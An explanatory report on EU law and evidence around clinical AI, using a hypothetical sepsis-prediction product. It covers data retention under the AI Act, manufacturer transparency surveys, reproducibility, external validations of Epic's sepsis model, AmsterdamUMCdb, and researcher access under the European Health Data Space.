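The better reading of the Act is that the company has no general duty to keep its data sets. Article 18 lists what providers must keep, and data sets are not on the list. The new Article 75a also suggests that there is no general duty, because it expressly lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to retain all data necessary for an assessment. That power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, which generally do not include medical devices. One could still argue that the Act implies a duty to keep the data, since the company must be able to demonstrate compliance on request and an authority's right of full access would be of little use if the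 company had deleted everything.

The company may still have good reasons to keep some of the records. The test data cover a fifth of the 200,000 admissions and include about 800 cases of sepsis. Keeping them would let an authority recalculate the accuracy figure and help the company investigate incidents. This purpose is specific enough to support a fixed retention period, although the company would still need a lawful basis and an exception for health data. Keeping all 200,000 records in case somebody asked for them would be harder to justify. The company would have to delete the data used for bias checks under Article 4a earlier in any case.

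The notified body inspects the data before sale, when they probably still exist. A market surveillance authority is more likely to become involved after a complaint or a death, which could be years later. By then the data may be gone, leaving the authority with only the technical documentation required by Annex IV. This must describe the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, and include signed test reports and accuracy figures for specific groups. Smaller companies may provide this in a simplified form, so their descriptions could be less detailed.

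| Question | With the description only | With the data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the 80% figure follow from the reported counts? | yes | yes |
| Do the described patients match the intended purpose? | largely | yes |
| Did the company label sepsis cases correctly? | no, only whether its stated method was reasonable | partly, and fully only with the hospital records |
| Did the same patient appear in both the training and test data? | no, only whether the company reported checking | yes, if the codes identify repeat admissions |
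| Does the software work for a group that nobody analysed at the time? | no | yes, if the data record the group and contain enough cases |

Suppose the file reports that the software caught 640 of 800 cases. An inspector can confirm that this is 80%. But if the company had quietly removed 100 difficult cases before the test, of which the software would have caught only 20, the true figure would be 660 out of 900, or about 73%. An inspector could not discover the removal from a consistent but incomplete description.

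The inspector could run the old version of the software on new patients if the company had kept a working copy. A poor result would justify action to protect patients, but it would not prove that the original test was dishonest.

Short log retention causes a different problem. If a patient dies in January and the family complains in September, the hospital may already have deleted the log showing whether an alert appeared. The patient's medical record usually lasts longer and may contain the temperatures and blood results. However, staff may have entered or corrected values later, so the record does not necessarily show what the software received at the time. The hospital could avoid this by keeping logs for longer in cases of sepsis or unexpected death.

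The rules for devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law gives equivalent protection that justifies limiting some of the AI Act's duties. It may limit the duties on documentation and logs, among others.

### What manufacturers disclose

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined 14 class IIb radiology products that were on the European market in January 2023. They searched the manufacturers' websites, open-access papers with authors from the companies, and EUDAMED. They then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial information.

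The 14 products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Seven had no public information about their training data. Only three had information on how people had labelled the data, and none had information on how an outsider could audit the product. Four were listed in EUDAMED, but their entries did not describe how the manufacturers had designed, developed or tested them.

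Vara, which analyses mammograms, had the best result but still left important gaps. Its published performance figures were broken down by screening site, equipment manufacturer and breast density, but not by ethnicity.

The study probably missed some information. One person scored all the products and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, and the search excluded papers by independent researchers. The scores also measure whether information was available, not whether it was correct. Fehr and colleagues dropped a question about whether researchers or regulators could access the training data, because they did not consider such access necessary for trustworthy AI. A low score therefore means a company published little even by a standard that did not require it to share the training data.

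*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 CE-marked AI products and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. A paper of the same name (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) updated the survey to March 2023 and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 products. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share rose from 39% to 81%, so new products alone do not explain the improvement.

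The quality of the evidence improved less. Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the manufacturer, compared with 49% in the first survey, although this difference could be due to chance. About a quarter of the papers assessed a product's effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs, rather than only its technical performance or accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues also note that the clinical evidence manufacturers submit under the MDR is not public, so papers are often all that a hospital can examine.

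The most recent survey, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), is narrower and covers 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules, small spots on a scan that may be cancer. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 60 studies on the other ten, four tested the AI prospectively and none measured whether patients did better.

These surveys show that CE-marked products have often had little public evidence to support them, but the surveys cannot show what manufacturers told notified bodies in confidence. All of them concern radiology, which has more commercial AI than other specialties, so their findings may not apply to software that predicts sepsis.

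### Is confidential inspection enough?

Manufacturers can reasonably argue for leaving inspection to regulators. A notified body can see records that no company could safely publish, demand new tests and refuse a certificate. Confidential inspection also limits access to patients' data and prevents competitors from copying methods that took years to develop. Publication might add little if most readers lack the skills to judge a training set.

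Confidential inspection depends on the inspectors using their powers well, which outsiders can rarely check. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and outsiders cannot tell from a certificate whether anyone looked at the data. Under the older device rules, the French company PIP held a valid certificate while it sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The French authority uncovered the fraud in 2010, which shows that a second confidential inspector can catch what the first one missed. The MDR has since introduced stricter rules, including unannounced audits.

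A stronger objection is that regulators and hospitals need to know different things. The notified body decides whether the sepsis software is acceptable for its intended purpose. Hospital D wants to know whether the software will work on its own wards, and whether a competing product would work better. It cannot answer either question from a certificate. Fehr and colleagues also point out that doctors may be liable when they use AI, and they call for specific, legally required disclosure to the public as well as to regulators.

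*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a scoping review, reports similar proposals. One is to make more information public through EUDAMED. Another is to amend the MDR to specify what manufacturers must tell users, including the types of data they used for training and validation.

Confidential inspection is a good way to check patient-level records, but it doesn't justify keeping the description of those records secret. The Act already requires the company to document where its data came from and how accurate the software is for different groups. The company could publish most of this at little cost, after combining very small groups to protect patients' privacy. Hospitals could then compare products before buying them, and researchers would know which claims to test.

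## What does it take to reproduce a clinical model, and how often can it be done?

To reproduce a clinical model, an outside team needs the same patient records and a full account of what the developers did with them. Few published studies provide both. Data protection explains much of the missing data but little of the missing code, because code rarely contains patient information. External validation is often easier to arrange, because a hospital can test a finished model on its own records.

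### What an outside team needs

Suppose a university team wants to reproduce the sepsis company's published figure of 80%. It would need the following:

| Item | In the sepsis study | Publishable without personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The 200,000 admissions as they stood when the company obtained them | rarely |
| Extraction rule | The database queries, and the dates on which the hospitals ran them | yes |
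| Cohort definition | Which admissions count, such as whether to include stays of less than a day | yes |
| Labels | Who had sepsis, and when it began | the rule yes, each patient's label rarely |
| Preprocessing | How the company converted units, removed impossible values and filled gaps | yes |
| Code | The programs and the software versions they ran on | usually |
| Random seed and split | How the company divided patients between training and testing | the seed yes, a list of patients rarely |
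| Weights | The numbers the model learned | depends on the model |
| Evaluation rule | Whether to count each patient once or every score separately | yes |

An exact extraction rule can partly replace the records, because hospital A could rerun the company's queries. The result would match only if the hospital still had the records in their original state, but hospitals correct diagnoses, merge duplicate files and change software.

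A random seed is the starting number for a computer's random choices, such as which patients go into the test set. The same seed produces the same test set only if the list of patients is also the same. If hospital B has deleted one record, the same seed may produce a quite different test set.

Preprocessing involves many small decisions. In *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, Alfieri, Zappalà and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury in intensive care. When a new measurement was missing, they reused the last blood test result for up to four days, but the last blood pressure or heart rate for only 12 hours. A team that used a one-day limit for both would give the model different inputs from the same records.

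Having the same database is not enough to reproduce a study if the paper describes these choices badly. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* reports an attempt to rebuild the patient groups in 28 studies that predicted deaths using MIMIC, an American intensive care database open to researchers. In more than half the studies, the rebuilt group was over 25% larger or smaller than the published one, because the papers did not clearly explain which patients were included.

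### How the cohort definition changes the result

Researchers often measure a model's performance by its AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a commercial sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Boston area, without showing its scores to staff. They reported results for different groups of patients and for three established definitions of sepsis:

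| Patients included | Definition of sepsis | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 198,494 visits | Sepsis-3, used mainly in research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Only those admitted through the emergency department, 43,247 visits | Sepsis-3 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Everyone | SEP-1, used for US quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Everyone | Adult Sepsis Event, used for US disease surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

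The first two rows use the same model and definition of sepsis. The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is largely due to the 68% of visits in which patients went home from the emergency department, which only the 0.89 figure includes. Only about 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily tell most of them from people who were seriously ill. Both figures are correct, but 0.75 is more useful to a hospital that wants alerts about admitted patients. If a paper reported 0.89 without mentioning the patients who went home, readers could easily misread the result and would find it hard to reproduce.

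The evaluation rule can matter as much. In a test of the same product at the University of Michigan, 13% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis. The figure was 2% when the researchers counted every score separately and looked only four hours ahead (Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### How often do researchers share data and code?

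In 2021, McDermott and colleagues reviewed 511 papers presented at machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019. Among the papers on health, 55% used public data and 21% shared their code, according to *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine*. Only 23% used data from more than one institution.

More recent reviews cover narrower fields. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) examined papers on artificial patient records. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) covered 371 studies of AI that explains its reading of a scan. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (2025) reviewed 41 studies, most of which tried to identify patients who should discuss their wishes for future care. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025) looked for trained models in 268 studies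 from leading radiology journals.

| Review | Data | Code or model |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues | 55% used public data | 21% shared code |
| *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* | 65% used public data | 26% linked to code |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | not compared here | 17.5% shared code, including partial code and code on request |
| *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* | 10% gave open data or a link, and 37% offered data on request | 2% (one study) shared code |
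| *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* | not compared here | 40% shared the model |

These figures do not give a single rate for clinical AI because they cover different fields and use different counting rules. They probably overstate how many studies an outsider could reproduce, because they measure what researchers made available or offered, not whether anyone obtained the same results with it. Researchers who offer to share data on request may also fail to do so.

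There is little sign of rapid improvement. In cancer imaging, 16% of studies up to 2023 offered code, compared with 19% of later studies. In the review of synthetic data, nearly two thirds of papers used public data, but only about a quarter had both public data and code, so most of the papers with public data lacked public code.

External validation is uncommon too. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of the records it analysed. The share was about one third in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, which also found that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested a model on patients from elsewhere.

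### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model shows why outside checks matter. The American company's electronic records software serves 54% of patients in the United States and 2.5% internationally, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates a sepsis score from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

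In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with who developed sepsis among nearly 30,000 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Since 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, roughly one in eight flagged patients had it.

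Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. The low threshold does affect the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold chosen. Transparency for customers does not help researchers whose hospitals use different software.

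Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Both figures could therefore be correct, although Michigan's definition was closer to what doctors need to know.

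Epic released a new version in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3. The study cannot have prompted this work, because Epic began it in February 2021, four months before the study was published (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Later tests confirmed the problem with the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or visits and found an AUROC of 0.65.

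The new version is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in 2026 and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 points out of 100, so one hospital could not safely copy another's.

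There are still reasons to be cautious about these results. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. It is also unclear how often the new version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves. At the four health systems, AUROC fell by no more than about 0.03 when the researchers used only scores from before that point. But Dutta and colleagues found that it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test order.

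As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. Hospitals therefore do not always stop using a model after a poor external result.

The Epic case shows that a hospital can find a serious problem with a model without the developer's training data. Hospital D could run the same kind of test, and the four American health systems did so without sharing patient data with each other. European hospitals also differ in their patients, treatment habits and the way they record sepsis, so a developer's figure may not hold there. The case does not show how the model performs in European hospitals or that a notified body would have certified it, and it provides little evidence about the GDPR.

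### A test in Italy and Spain

Alfieri and colleagues trained a kidney-injury model on 15,199 admissions from Boston and Amsterdam, then connected it to the records systems of two hospitals in Italy and one in Spain. Between May and October 2023 they followed 329 patients there. AUROC was 0.96 and 0.87 in the Italian hospitals and 0.82 in the Spanish one, compared with 0.95 on the Amsterdam patients set aside for testing.

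The model held up reasonably well, but the samples were small. At the hospital with the best result, only ten patients developed the kidney injury that the model predicts. The lead author works for U-Care Medical, a company in Turin, so the validation was external but not fully independent.

### AmsterdamUMCdb

The Amsterdam records came from AmsterdamUMCdb, an intensive care database that the university hospital Amsterdam UMC opened to researchers in November 2019. No other European hospital had done this before, according to *Recently added to EASY* (2019), an announcement by DANS, the Dutch national archive that hosted the database. The first version contains almost a billion measurements and medication records from 23,106 admissions between 2003 and 2016.

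*A guide to sharing open healthcare data* (de Kok, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hospital prepared patient data under the GDPR's exception for scientific research, because asking more than 20,000 former patients for consent was not feasible. The team left out patients who had opted out, replaced patient and admission numbers, and deleted direct identifiers, images and nearly all free text. It also replaced dates with the time since admission. It then estimated the risk of re-identification and removed more details, repeating both steps until outside reviewers were satisfied.

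The estimate used a formula that Elbers (2026), in *How to reuse data*, also presents:

P(re-identification) = P(access) × P(intention) × P(re-identification if the data were public)

The team applied it to three hypothetical attackers: a friendly researcher who recognises an acquaintance, a dishonest researcher who uses public information, and an insurance company that uses its own files. The dishonest researcher posed the greatest risk. The team assumed that this person had access, a 10% chance of trying, and a 50% chance of success against the most exposed patients, for a risk of 5% (1 × 0.10 × 0.50). The team estimated that removing only the 18 identifiers on a standard American list would have left over half of the patients open to re-identification by such a researcher.

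External auditors concluded that the database was anonymous under the GDPR. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that 10% of researchers would try to re-identify patients, because nobody can observe that share. Without this assumption, the risk for the most exposed patients would be 50%. The audit was careful, but the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines give little weight to a lack of motive, so a regulator applying them might not reach the same conclusion.

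Access to AmsterdamUMCdb has always been conditional. Applicants must complete a course, get the signature of a practising intensive care doctor, and use the data only for non-commercial scientific research. At first, approved researchers could download the files from the national archive. Amsterdam UMC's *ESICM Datathon 2026 End User License Agreement for AmsterdamUMCdb* (2025) set stricter terms for a research event in January and February 2026. Participants could use the database only on a cloud platform and could not copy any part of it. They also had to give the administrators their code or publish it in the project's repository. A breach would cost at least €10,000, plus €1,000 for each day it continued.

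The event used a new version, named after Van Gogh, which covers 78,000 admissions from 2003 to 2023. It combines records from three hospital systems in a common format, OMOP, which should make it easier to run the same code on other hospitals' data. In June 2026, Elbers expected the final release before the end of the year. Anyone reproducing an older study would still need the older version.

Researchers have used AmsterdamUMCdb for more than training models. *Effects of secular changes in tidal volume and respiratory rate* studied how changes in the size and frequency of breaths affected the mechanical power that ventilators applied to patients' lungs. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* combined AmsterdamUMCdb with four other databases to predict when patients could breathe without a ventilator.

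MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital in Boston, is used far more widely than AmsterdamUMCdb. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, found 1,307 clinical studies based on open intensive care databases up to August 2022. MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC, appeared in 905 of them and AmsterdamUMCdb in six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AmsterdamUMCdb, which was less than three years old at the time, and the review left out studies that used a database only for external validation.

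MIMIC is also easier to access. Researchers anywhere can use its current version after completing a course, signing an agreement and registering on the PhysioNet website. They don't need an intensive care doctor's signature. But easier access cannot explain the whole difference, because a Swiss database, HiRID, is available through the same website and Kallout and colleagues found no studies based on it. MIMIC's long head start and the number of researchers who already know it probably matter as well.

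### Is privacy law the main obstacle?

Privacy law is probably the main obstacle to publishing detailed patient records, but not to reproducibility as a whole. Even a successful project such as AmsterdamUMCdb had to remove notes and images that some models need. In Germany, the section 6 ban on passing records to third parties can prevent a hospital from sharing identifiable records under that law, however well it prepares them.

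de Kok and colleagues call it a misconception that the GDPR works against sharing health data. They compared AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID with two Spanish databases of COVID-19 patients, and all four had found a lawful way to share. One of the Spanish databases did so with pseudonymised records to which the GDPR still applied. However, the teams considered the legal and ethical questions the hardest part of the work, and a study of four successes cannot show how many hospitals gave up. Ethics committees had stopped earlier attempts by intensive care departments in Belgium and Spain.

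Each of the four databases took four to eight person-months of work, much of it outside working hours, and none had a way to earn the money back. In Amsterdam, two full-time staff spent about a month extracting and de-identifying the data, while the legal and ethical process took 9 to 12 months. Privacy law therefore accounts for some of the work.

Hospitals record data differently, so before they can use a model, someone has to match its inputs to each hospital's names, units and practices. Dutta and colleagues had to do this even though all their hospitals used the same records system. Common formats such as OMOP help, but one hospital may still measure lactate more often than another.

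Epic's model is proprietary, and only customers can get full details of how Epic developed it. A company may keep its weights and labelling rules secret to protect its investment rather than to protect patients.

**Incentives to share data are weak.** Elbers notes that researchers may see the data as their own property, and that hospitals may see it as a source of revenue or fear that outsiders will discover poor care. The 2026 licence offers one kind of reward by requiring participants to give the intensive care professionals running the event a chance to qualify as co-authors.

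Missing code is the best evidence that privacy law is not the only obstacle to reproducing clinical models. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) finds that open-science practice remains limited among researchers who use MIMIC, even though the data are available and the database has a public code repository.

Journal rules seem to affect what authors share. In the radiology review, only the journal *Radiology* required authors to disclose their code, and 14 of its 21 studies using deep learning, which trains large neural networks, did so. The journal did not require authors to share the trained model, and only two studies did. The sample is small and comes from one prestigious journal, so the rule may not be the only reason so many disclosed their code, but the same authors were much more willing to share what the journal required.

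Convenience also affects whether models are shared. Across all the journals, 73% of studies using regression shared the model, compared with 12% of those using deep learning. A regression model can fit in a small table, whereas a neural network needs separate files and instructions, and its weights may carry a greater privacy risk. Journals could require every author to share the code, cohort definition and labelling rule without any change to data-protection law.

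## Can researchers work on health records without receiving a copy?

Under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), researchers will analyse records on a computer system that a public body controls, and will take away only anonymous results. Most of the rules apply from 26 March 2029. The permit system should make external validation easier to arrange, because it overrides most national bans on sharing records. Reproducing a study exactly may become harder, because the data must be deleted after the permit expires.

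### From catalogue to permit

The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires hospitals and other health data holders to describe their data sets for a public national catalogue, and an EU catalogue connects the national ones. A researcher could therefore check whether a hospital has timed temperature readings before applying for them. Some data sets will also have a label describing their quality, including completeness and coverage. The label is compulsory if public money paid for collecting the data. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) from DG SANTE, the Commission's health department, the label is optional for ordinary hospital records because that money pays for treatment rather than data collection. The records that clinical models most need may therefore have no label.

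The researcher then applies to a health data access body, which each member state must designate. In the application, the researcher names the people who will use the data, states the purpose, lists the records and software needed, and explains why anonymous data would not be enough. Both companies and universities can apply.

Article 53(1)(e)(ii) allows the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems. The work must be scientific research that serves public health, health technology assessment, or the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices. Article 54 prohibits using the records to make decisions that harm the people concerned, set insurance premiums, advertise, or develop harmful products.

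The EHDS also removes much of the legal difficulty that the sepsis company faced in Germany. Under Recital 52, the regulation provides the safeguards that the GDPR's exceptions for health data require, and member states cannot add conditions such as consent. They may keep stricter rules only for certain data, including genetic and biobank data. From 2029, Germany's ban on passing treatment records to third parties should therefore not prevent hospitals A and B from supplying those records under a permit. The applicant still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

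It is less clear whether everything the EHDS treats as research also counts as research under the GDPR. DG SANTE considers the concept equally broad in both laws. In its comments on the EDPB's draft research guidelines, Tampere University considers the EHDS definition broader and asks the Board how permits fit with the GDPR's rules on research. Until this is settled, a company with a permit cannot be sure that it has all the GDPR's research privileges.

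| Step | Normal limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| The hospitals supply the records | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the data and opens access | 2 months | longer if the access body specifies it |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

Access bodies can charge for assessing applications and preparing data, and can pass on hospitals' costs. They must give the applicant an estimate before issuing a permit. Member states may reduce the fees for university researchers and very small companies. Someone who needs only a few statistics, such as the number of sepsis cases by age group, can ask the access body to calculate them instead.

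Permit holders work in a secure processing environment, which only the people named in the permit can enter. They normally see pseudonymised records, without the key. The environment logs what they do, and the access body checks every file they want to download. Taking personal data out of the environment or trying to identify a patient can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

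Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, although the access body can extend the deadline. Access bodies must also publish the applications, permits and refusals. Outsiders will therefore be able to see who used which records and why, without seeing the records themselves.

### The right to opt out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out affects only permits issued afterwards. DG SANTE explains that removing people from an existing data set would change the results from one day to the next and make it impossible to check the analysis. National law can let certain public bodies, and others doing public health work, use opted-out patients' data if they cannot get the data they need another way.

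Opt-outs could make data less representative if some groups opt out more than others. If 15% of a minority ethnic group opted out, a data set with 120 sepsis cases from that group would shrink to about 102. The regulation requires that patients be given information about the benefits and drawbacks of opting out, but they don't have to consider it when deciding.

### Which rules are ready?

From March 2029, researchers can apply for hospital records and most other categories of data. From 26 March 2031, they can also apply for genetic data, data from clinical trials and research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health.

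Much of the detail depends on implementing acts, binding technical rules that the Commission adopts. By 26 March 2027, the Commission must adopt the acts on application and permit templates, secure processing environments, dataset descriptions, the quality label, and HealthData@EU, the network for cross-border requests.

The European Commission has adopted at least one implementing act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026), which sets up the board where member states coordinate their work. A draft on the cross-border network was open for comment in September 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). Two other drafts concern patient care rather than research. One covers the network for sharing records when patients seek treatment abroad, discussed in the EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft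 Commission Implementing Regulation on MyHealth@EU* (2026). The other covers how patients and staff prove their identity, discussed in separate EDPS comments (2026).

The most detailed preparation for secure processing environments comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project of national health bodies. Its *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum requirements to inform the Commission's act, but is not binding.

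### One validation in two countries

Suppose that in 2030 a university wants to test the sepsis software on a year's admissions at hospital D and at hospital E, which is in another member state. Neither hospital supplied training data. Each admits 30,000 patients a year, of whom about 600 develop sepsis.

The university submits one application on 1 April 2030, and the system forwards it to the access bodies in both countries. Each decides separately, so one could refuse while the other agrees. If everyone meets the normal deadlines, the team has its permits by 1 July and can start work by 1 December. If everyone uses the full extensions, it starts in June 2031 at the earliest.

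The team also needs a working copy of the software inside the environment. The EHDS obliges the hospitals to supply records but does not oblige the company to supply its product for testing, and Hospital D's licence might not allow the software to be used for that purpose. A company that expected a bad result could therefore prevent the test, even with both permits in place.

The two countries could ask the Commission to host the records in one environment, but it may be simpler to run the same test separately in each country and add up the counts. Suppose the software catches 468 of 600 cases at hospital D (78%) and 432 of 600 at hospital E (72%), which is 75% overall. The access bodies check the tables and release them, perhaps after combining some very small age groups. If the team finishes in June 2031, it has until December 2032 to publish.

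### Could a second team repeat it?

The best time to repeat the test is while the first team's permit is valid. Recital 74 lists access for reviewers of a scientific paper as a reason to extend a permit. The permit must cover this use, so the team should preferably mention it in the original application. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more. To save money, the access body can move the data to slower storage, which *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) describes as an option for reproducibility during the permit's lifetime.

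The data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit expiring. The access body may keep the "formula" for creating the data set if the research team asks. A second team with a new permit could then request the same kind of extract from the hospitals, but it might not get the same records, because the hospitals may have corrected some diagnoses and patients may have opted out since the first permit.

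Suppose opt-outs remove 5% of the sepsis cases, leaving 1,140 of the original 1,200. The first team found that the software caught 900 cases and missed 300. If the software had caught all 60 of the removed cases, the second team would get a detection rate of 73.7%. If it had missed all 60, they would get 78.9%. A result of 60% would therefore point to a serious error in one of the analyses or a large change in the records, but a result of 74% would not show whether the original 75% was exactly right.

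Storing the formula should be routine, since it costs little and, if properly written, contains no patient records. Keeping the extract is a harder choice because it prolongs the privacy risk, but a few years of restricted storage would allow an exact check.

The EHDS might also let outsiders access the company's original training data. Under Recital 59, organisations that develop health-care products count as data holders, although very small companies are generally exempt. If the sepsis company still had hospital A's extract, a university could arguably apply to use it in a secure environment. The company could ask for its trade secrets to be protected, but the access body would decide what protection was necessary. The body would have to refuse access if it could not satisfactorily address a serious risk to those secrets.

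### Can a trained model leave the environment?

Users may download only non-personal data, so they can download a model only if it is anonymous. Anonymity is much easier to show for a simple formula than for a large neural network.

Schlünder and colleagues describe permitted exports as aggregated and anonymised results. A strict reading of that description could exclude model weights, but the regulation's broader wording would allow an anonymous model. In the UK, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) called for separate checks on trained models at each stage of a project, before release. Access bodies will need expertise in such checks, because the methods for checking a table of results do not work on millions of weights.

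If a company trains a model for months and the access body then refuses to release it, the company cannot install the model in hospitals and so has no product. The company should agree on the tests for release before training starts.

### What happens when a notified body wants to see the data?

The sepsis company may have to show its training and test data to its notified body, but it has no copy to show if it trained the model in a secure environment. It is also not allowed to give access to anyone not named in the permit.

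The company can avoid this conflict by asking for a permit that names the notified body's assessors. The AI Act allows secure remote access, so having the assessors work inside the environment should satisfy both laws. The permit should last until the assessment is complete, with some time for questions afterwards.

Later inspections are harder to plan for. A market surveillance authority investigating a death may find that the company's permit has expired and only the technical documentation remains. The authority could apply for its own permit, because Article 53(1)(b) covers regulatory work, but it would receive a new extract. The company would also need a new permit each year to test its software on that year's patients because, according to DG SANTE, only public bodies can have a permit that includes future updates to the data.

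### Finland's experience

Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data dates from 2019 and resembles the EHDS in several ways. Suomi.fi's *Data permit for secondary use social and health register data* explains that the authority Findata grants permits when researchers combine data from several organisations or use data from private providers. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* describes how researchers then analyse the data in an audited environment. The Act gives Findata three months to decide on a complete application, and three more in complex cases. Researchers pay for the permit, the preparation of the data and the use of the environment.

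CSC, Finland's national computing centre for research, argues that the law has made research slow and expensive. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, says that no environment outside Finland met the Act's requirements, which made it difficult to combine Finnish and foreign data in international projects.

*European health regulations reduce registry-based research* tried to measure the effect by counting permits from 2014 to 2023. Finnish university hospitals approved a median of 5.5% fewer permits a year from 2020 to 2023. The study estimated that the national total of new permits in 2023, including Findata's, was 46.9% lower than it would otherwise have been.

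The larger figure comes from a linear model, which assumes that earlier growth would have continued, so it may include the effects of the pandemic and other changes after 2019. Research may also have fallen less than permits did, since one Findata permit can replace several from different organisations. Still, the estimate fits the researchers' complaints, and the gap is large enough to justify monitoring the EHDS closely from the start.

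Finland has responded by narrowing the law. Since 1 January 2026, it has not applied to obtaining register data for clinical trials, clinical investigations of medical devices, or performance studies of in vitro diagnostics, according to Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025). Ethics committees and, for trials, the medicines agency assess whether the data are necessary. A trial in which nurses respond to sepsis alerts could benefit from this change, but a validation study using only old records probably could not.

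A broader government bill, published by the Finnish Parliament, is meant to make Finland more attractive for research while protecting privacy and national security. It was due to take effect on 1 May 2026. Dittmar & Indrenius expects the reform to give data sources and users more control over how they anonymise results, which could save time. CSC wants a more comprehensive revision and uniform practices across Europe.

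The EHDS should avoid one of Finland's problems, because secure environments in every member state will have to meet the same requirements. It also leaves existing routes open, so a university and a hospital can still agree to share data under national law. But it shares the features of Finland's system that can cause delays and costs, including central permits, extraction by each data holder and checks on every download. TEHDAS2 recommends preparing for automation and encouraging a market of specialised environments, which could reduce both the delays and the costs.

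### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sending their records anywhere. A coordinator sends each hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the changed weights, and the coordinator averages them and sends the new version back. This continues until the model stops improving. Larger hospitals usually count for more in the average:

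w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w₁ is a weight from the first hospital and n₁ is its number of records. If a hospital with 30,000 records returns 0.40 and one with 10,000 returns 0.60, the new weight is 0.45.

This keeps the records where they are, but the weights may still reveal something about them. It also makes errors harder to find, because nobody can look at all the records together. If one hospital records temperatures in Fahrenheit, the coordinator may notice only that the model performs badly.

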